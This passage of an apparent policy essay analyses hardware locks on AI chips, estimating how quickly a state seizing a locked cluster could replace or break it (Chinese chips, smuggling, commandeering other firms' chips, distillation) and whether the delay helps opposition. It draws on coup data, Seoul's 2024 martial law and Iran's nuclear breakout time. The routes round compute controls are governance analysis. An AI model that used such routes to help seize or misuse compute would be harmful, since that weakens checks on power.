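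A seized building would also help China less. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.25 for a cluster of actual H100s. If the state filled an H100 building with the kind of Huawei chips used at Horinger, the building's power supply would support only about 60 percent of the original computing capacity. The state would have to build elsewhere for the rest, and each building at Horinger has taken about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation.

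China's position should improve. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under an optimistic assumption about China's memory industry. At that rate Huawei could replace today's Colossus 2 in about a month, though by then the clusters that matter will be much larger.

### A state with no chip industry

A state without its own chip industry can buy chips only if the countries that make them allow it. After a seizure, they would probably refuse. The state might turn to China, but China does not make enough chips for itself. The state could also rent computing power in another country, but that country's government could cut it off.

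Chip smuggling into China is the best evidence of how much a determined buyer can obtain illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses criminal cases and press investigations to estimate that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025, or 40,000 a month.

Few other countries could match China's chip smuggling. Trading the banned chips is legal there, reporters found 70 to 100 sellers, and the country has a large AI industry to buy them. Epoch AI doubts that even China will smuggle in the millions of chips needed to catch up with the largest American companies.

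A smaller cluster is much easier to replace. If each of the about 64,000 chips in the first part of Stargate UAE is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, a state would need 160,000 H100-equivalents to replace them. Smuggling that many would take four months at China's 2025 rate, or 40 months at a tenth of that rate. American prosecutors allege that one scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI estimates contained 141,000 H100-equivalents. One operation of that size would nearly replace the Stargate UAE chips, and a Gulf state could afford it even at black-market prices, which can be double the normal ones. But American investigators would be watching for such orders after a seizure, and they have recently disrupted several major smuggling operations.

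### What shortens the wait

The quickest way to replace locked chips is to take unlocked ones from someone else. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is more than 10 million H100-equivalents, or almost nine times the compute of Colossus 2. In the simple model, commandeering enough chips to raise U from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the wait from 8 months to 4, and raising U to 1 eliminates the wait.

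The American government could therefore replace almost any single locked cluster within weeks if these companies' chips remained unlocked and it was willing to take them. It would have to displace paying customers, and the companies would probably go to court. Some of the chips are abroad, and a large training run works best on chips in one place. Even so, a lock on one developer's cluster does little to restrain a government that can use other companies' chips. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. To restrain the government, the lock would have to cover most large clusters in the country, whoever owned them.

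Better algorithms also reduce the wait, because the state needs fewer chips to do the same work. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites research finding that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. With that improvement, the state is ready when

U + rT = G × 2^(−T/8)

With the original numbers and constant supply, T falls from 8 months to about 4.7. The state would need access to the improved methods, and some of the people who know them might leave the country or refuse to help. The gain also applies only if the state wants a fixed level of ability, rather than to keep up with foreign rivals whose algorithms will also be improving.

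A state can save more time through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of an existing one. In January 2025, a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek released R1, which performed roughly as well. Egan notes that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, possibly through distillation. Companies can try to stop people from distilling their models through online services, but a government that had copied a model's weights could generate as many outputs as its own chips allowed.

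Running an existing model takes even fewer chips. Suppose the government wants to search intercepted messages and needs only 15 percent of the locked cluster's capacity. G is then 0.15, and the state already has 0.2, so it can start immediately. The amount of compute needed for this use is also falling. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of compute became about 1.8 times as useful for such work. Locks on a large training cluster therefore cannot keep a state from using a model it already has, unless unlocked chips are scarce throughout the country.

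## Whether delay is worth having

A determined state can eventually get the computing it wants, by breaking the locks or by rebuilding without them. The main remaining argument for the locks is that they give others time to react. Aarne and Petrie make this argument about a state that leaves an international agreement by producing its own unlocked chips. The argument applies equally to a government that seizes a cluster at home, if someone can use that time to stop the government.

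### Comparing delay with the speed of opposition

Effective opposition might be a parliamentary vote that soldiers respect, a general strike or an ultimatum from other countries. Suppose it takes an average time τ to form, and that on any day before it has formed, it is equally likely to do so. The chance that it forms within a delay D is

1 − e^(−D/τ)

If the locks hold for 7 days and opposition takes 3 days on average, that chance is about 0.90. If opposition takes 6 months on average, it is about 0.04. The table adds three longer delays, based on the earlier estimates: a few weeks to break a firmware lock with its maker's help, 6 months to break a lock built into the silicon, and 16 months to replace the largest current cluster with Chinese chips.

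| Delay | Opposition takes 3 days on average | 1 month | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 3 weeks | over 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 6 months | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 16 months | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.93 |

A three-week delay is almost as good as a 16-month one if opposition forms within days, but a firmware lock achieves very little if opposition takes half a year to form.

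The biggest omission from this formula is that the government can use the same time to arrest its opponents. Suppose it takes an average time σ to suppress the opposition for good, and that whichever happens first is final. The chance that opposition forms in time is then

σ/(σ + τ) × (1 − e^(−D(1/τ + 1/σ)))

If opposition takes 6 months on average to organize and suppression takes 3, opposition has a 0.32 chance of organizing during a 6-month delay, compared with 0.63 without suppression. Longer delays barely help, because the chance can never exceed one third. But if opposition takes 3 days on average, the same threat of suppression reduces its chance of organizing within a week only from 0.90 to 0.88. Delay therefore helps most when people can organize faster than the police can arrest them.

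The formula also treats opposition as effective as soon as it forms, although the opposition may still lose. And it assumes the government needs the locked chips to win, but a leader who can take power with soldiers alone loses little by waiting for the chips.

### How quickly coups are decided

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Most were attempts by soldiers to overthrow a government, whereas a host state that seizes a cluster is already the government. But coups and seizures both depend on whether officers and officials cooperate.

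Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which people try to join the side they expect everyone else to join. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that officers in Ghana told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Plotters therefore try to make people think the coup has already succeeded. Singh told WNYC Studios that appearing inevitable matters most in a coup.

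Such contests usually end quickly. The plotters in the Soviet coup of August 1991 had more forces than Boris Yeltsin, but he persuaded people that the army was deserting the plotters. They called off their attack on the parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. Japanese officers who occupied central Tokyo in February 1936 held out for four days, mainly because the generals sent to stop them wanted to avoid a battle in the capital. The Turkish coup attempt of 2016 failed overnight. In December 2025, soldiers tried to overthrow the government of Benin and failed within hours, according to ThePrint.

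These cases suggest that τ is a few days or less when opposition forms at all. They provide little evidence about governments that take years to capture the courts, because people may never recognize a moment to resist.

Under the coordination theory, locks also have a use that the formula does not include. A leader who has promised his generals an all-seeing AI system and then cannot start it looks less likely to win. He might bluff, because few officers could check whether the chips were running. Keyholders could make bluffing harder by immediately announcing that they had refused to sign.

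Researchers disagree about whether civilians affect the outcome of coups. Singh concludes that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that crowds played a large part in defeating the Turkish plotters. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) counts dozens of occasions in recent decades when citizens challenged coups through mass protest and noncooperation. If Singh is right, delay mainly gives officers time to change sides, and a lock is most useful if they know about it.

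### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's martial law of December 2024 is a closer comparison, because the president himself was trying to overcome the other branches of government. Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly, which can vote to end martial law. The times in the table come from Newsday (2024).

| Time | Since the declaration | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:29 p.m. | – | Yoon declares martial law on television |
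| 11:00 p.m. | 31 minutes | Martial law takes effect; crowds gather at the Assembly |
| About 11:15 p.m. | 46 minutes | Lawmakers rush to the building; the opposition leader livestreams his journey |
| 11:28 p.m. | 59 minutes | The military announces a ban on political activity |
| About midnight | 1.5 hours | More than 150 lawmakers have arrived, enough for a vote |
| 12:35 a.m. | 2.1 hours | The speaker opens the session |
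| 1:02 a.m. | 2.6 hours | Lawmakers vote 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | 6 hours | Martial law formally ends |

Yoon had tried to prevent the vote. According to the Constitutional Court's ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), he told commanders to break down the doors and drag people out before enough lawmakers had arrived. Police blocked the entrances, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. The defense minister also asked military counterintelligence to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and party leaders. The court found that lawmakers could vote quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police were slow to carry out their orders.

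An operating license would probably have outlasted the whole crisis. If Yoon had seized a locked cluster just after its 12-hour license was renewed, he could have used it until 10:29 the next morning, six hours after martial law ended. Chips under a general license keep running until it expires, so a usurper can use them without further approval during the hours that matter most. Requiring approval for each job would work better. A search of phone records for those 14 people would then have needed new signatures immediately.

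Even job approval might miss the preparations. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that an appeals court ruled Yoon had sent drones into North Korea to provoke it and create a pretext for martial law. A request to plan those flights would have looked like ordinary defense work.

Seoul is an encouraging example partly because Yoon planned badly. The judges who convicted him of insurrection in February 2026 and sentenced him to life in prison took into account that his plan was not very sophisticated and that he had tried to limit live ammunition, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Both sides appealed. A better-prepared president might have closed the Assembly before going on television, so the six hours are closer to a best case than an average.

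### Breakout time in the Iran deal

Governments have already tried to base a policy on a fixed amount of delay. A country's nuclear breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one bomb. Lengthening Iran's breakout time was among the most important criteria for the 2015 nuclear deal, according to Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*.

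The target for Iran's breakout time was one year. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, trace it to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, a former White House adviser, who said a year's notice would leave more than enough time to destroy the facility. Within a year it had become the official American position, and Britain's foreign secretary called it the negotiators' "key red line." KCUR (2015) reported that President Obama put the breakout time before the deal at two or three months and said the deal would give the world "over a year to respond."

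Critics disagreed about what anybody could do in a year. Chin and Lincy argued that a year was too short for new sanctions to work, so the deal depended on a threat of military force. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* also doubted that the international community would respond in time. The International Crisis Group pointed out that the United States could launch air strikes within days, so it made little practical difference whether Iran needed 6, 12 or 24 months.

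Both criticisms can be correct, because they assume different values of τ. If a military response takes 5 days on average, a delay of 6 months is already ample. If sanctions take an average of two years to change a government's mind, they work within one year with probability 0.39 and within two years with probability 0.63. A lock's designers would need to know which response the delay is meant to allow. Few countries would bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed state, so foreign opposition to an American or Chinese seizure would probably rely on slower measures such as sanctions.

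The Iran nuclear deal created delay by limiting centrifuges and uranium stocks. Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) finds that, for at least ten years, these limits would have kept Iran at least a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb, if it used only its declared facilities. An earlier version of the report (Congressional Research Service, 2025) noted that the deal's text did not explicitly require this one-year margin.

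The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually exceeded those limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, American military intelligence thought by May 2025 that Iran would need "probably less than one week." Iran got there without the sudden dash that the policy was designed to detect. A state could similarly shorten its replacement time by openly collecting unlocked chips over several years, and there might be no day on which anyone felt obliged to act.

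Even if Iran had returned to the old limits, its breakout time would not have fully recovered. It would have been less than a year, partly because Iran had developed better centrifuges in the meantime. Likewise, a state that has learned how to break a lock will still know how after promising to stop.

### Making the time usable

Breakout time has to be judged together with monitoring and the ability to respond, as War on the Rocks argued during the negotiations. The delay provided by locks on AI chips has the same limitation. If the locks cause a delay of D and nobody notices the seizure for a time d, opponents have only D − d to act. With a 6-month delay and opponents who take a month on average to organize, their chance of organizing in time is over 0.99 if they learn of the seizure at once, but 0.63 if a secrecy order hides it for five months.

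Keyholders could reduce d by publishing a weekly notice that they have signed only approved jobs. If a court silenced them, the missing notice would serve as a warning. A government might order them to keep publishing, and a coerced keyholder might comply, so it would help if some notices came from abroad.

An alarm also has to reach somebody with the power to act. Yoon's declaration reached lawmakers who had the legal power to end martial law and could get into the building to use it. If a president seized an American cluster, Congress could withhold money and courts could issue orders, but neither could switch off the chips. A power company or the cluster's own technicians could, so they may be more useful to warn in the first few hours.

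### Agreements between rival states

Delay can also help the side that breaks an agreement between states, as Aarne and Petrie's model of two rivals shows. As before, W is the value of winning an unrestrained AI race when keeping the agreement is worth 1, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.

The first side to defect can expect W(1 − c)q and the other side W(1 − c)(1 − q), so neither gains by leaving as long as

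q < 1/(W(1 − c))

Aarne and Petrie suggest W = 1.5 and c = 0.1 as reasonable values. They base c partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, the agreement holds unless the first defector has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, that limit falls to 56 percent.

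If catastrophe is likely enough, defecting does not pay even for a side that is sure to win. That happens when c is greater than 1 − 1/W, or one third for W = 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print this condition as c greater than 1/W, which does not follow from their payoffs and would give two thirds.)

Locks change q. Under an agreement based only on verification, chips report what they run but do not block forbidden work. If one side detects the other cheating, it can start racing the same day, so q stays close to 0.5. Under binding rules, a side that has secretly learned to break its locks can race while the rules still restrict its rival's chips. The honest side then loses time because of its own locks, and q rises.

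If W = 2 and c = 0.2, the limit on q is 0.625. An agreement with quick verification and q = 0.55 would hold, but one with binding locks would fail if a secret break raised q to 0.8. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone is probably more stable, if it can address the dangers that led to the agreement.

They recognize that if a verification agreement collapses, both sides have large numbers of unrestricted chips and can begin a very fast race. That raises c, which makes the collapse more dangerous but defection less attractive. They also recognize that binding locks would be more stable if a state could win, or cause a catastrophe, within a few hours of breaking the rules. In 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible, but it becomes more plausible as AI improves.

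The model gives less support to agreements when one side has a large lead. A leading state that expects to win a race 80 percent of the time, and values winning 1.5 times as much as the agreement, will join only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent. The weaker state might offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. The model also counts losing to a rival and being destroyed as equally bad, with a value of 0. Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed, so the model makes racing look somewhat worse than it is.

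Their conclusion favors verification between rivals, but verification alone would not restrain a government at home. A report that the president is misusing a cluster would alert the opposition but not delay him. Countries that wanted protection against both rivals and their own government might therefore combine international verification with domestic locks whose keys foreign states do not control.

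### Sabotage as an alternative

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang rely on a different source of delay. They argue that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, attacks on its data centers. Because every major power knows this, the threat should deter such a bid. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction," by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

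Sabotage works whether or not chips have locks built in. But it could start a war, and rivals have to know where the project is and how far along it is. It would also do little for citizens whose own government was misusing AI, unless that misuse threatened another power.

Locks could make this kind of deterrence less dangerous. A rival that saw a seized cluster stop when its license expired would have weeks or months to negotiate before it had to decide whether to attack. But the delay also gives the rival a deadline. If its experts expect the locks to fail in six months, its generals may recommend a strike before then.

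Iran's experience supports both possibilities. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, when its breakout time was close to zero, which suggests that they would have had less reason to hurry if it had been longer. Yet the Crisis Group had found that Iran's breakout time was under six months for four years before the nuclear deal, and that Iran did not rush to build a bomb. A country with a short breakout time may not intend to build a bomb, and rivals may attack a government that was only keeping its options open.

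The strikes also took away much of the outside world's early warning about Iran's nuclear program. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), international inspectors left Iran in June 2025 and have not been able to examine the bombed sites, and it is unclear how much damage those strikes or the second campaign, which began in February 2026, did to the program. By November, inspectors were "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let them visit, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An attack on a locked cluster might similarly gain time while making it harder to learn how much time it had gained.

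### The cost to lawful governments

The lock requires keyholders' signatures whether the person seeking access is a usurper or a president facing a real attack, so it may delay both. Keyholders would presumably sign in a real emergency, but they might be asleep, cut off, or unconvinced because they were not allowed to see the evidence.

Let b be the yearly chance of a power grab in which the chips matter, s the chance that delay allows others to defeat it when they otherwise would not, and H the harm it would do. Let a be the yearly chance of a real emergency in which the keyholders fail to sign in time, and E the harm from that failure. Delay is worth having if

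b × s × H > a × E

If b is 0.1 percent, s is 0.3 and a successful power grab is 100 times as harmful as a failed emergency response, a has to be below 3 percent for delay to be worth having. Nobody knows these numbers, and a country at war would put a and E much higher than one at peace. The comparison still shows why a scheme with unreliable keyholders might do more harm than good, even if power grabs are terrible.

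Designers could copy South Korea's constitution, which lets the president act first and the Assembly overrule him afterward. For example, two of five keyholders could authorize 24 hours of emergency use, and a third would have to sign for it to continue. But Yoon's attempt was over in six hours, so a usurper who controlled two keys might not need more than the first 24 hours. It would be safer to limit emergency use to purposes the keyholders had approved in advance, such as defending power grids from cyberattack.

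Rivals can also gain during the delay. If world AI compute keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year and one country's total stays flat for six months, the rest of the world will have about 1.6 times as much as before. This matters most when the locks cover nearly all of the country's chips, which is also when they restrain its government best. A lawful government can avoid most of this loss by persuading the keyholders, whereas a usurper would have to accept it or share power. However, the loss might make generals and business leaders side with a usurper who promised to end it.

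### When a day of computing is worth months

AI progress may reduce the value of a given delay. Forethought expects that AI systems more capable than human experts could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in one day. At that rate, each copy of the system could do two weeks to six months of planning during a 12-hour license. A seizer could use the system to design a propaganda campaign and choose whom to arrest, then carry out the plan after the chips stopped.

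AI could also remove the hesitation that saved the Assembly in Seoul. If robots had guarded the building, or software had issued the arrest orders, there might have been no reluctant soldiers to give lawmakers those two and a half hours. In the model's terms, suppression would become faster while opposition still depended on people hearing the news and getting to the right place.

Opponents could use AI too, if they still had access. It might help lawyers prepare a challenge within minutes or help citizens check a false claim that the army had changed sides. A government that seized the country's largest cluster might shut down public AI services, which would make access to models hosted elsewhere more valuable.

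For this kind of contest, even 12-hour licenses may be too long, and keyholders would need to approve dangerous jobs one at a time. That would be less convenient than automatic renewal, but adding six months to the end of the delay would help little if a usurper could use the chips freely on the first night.
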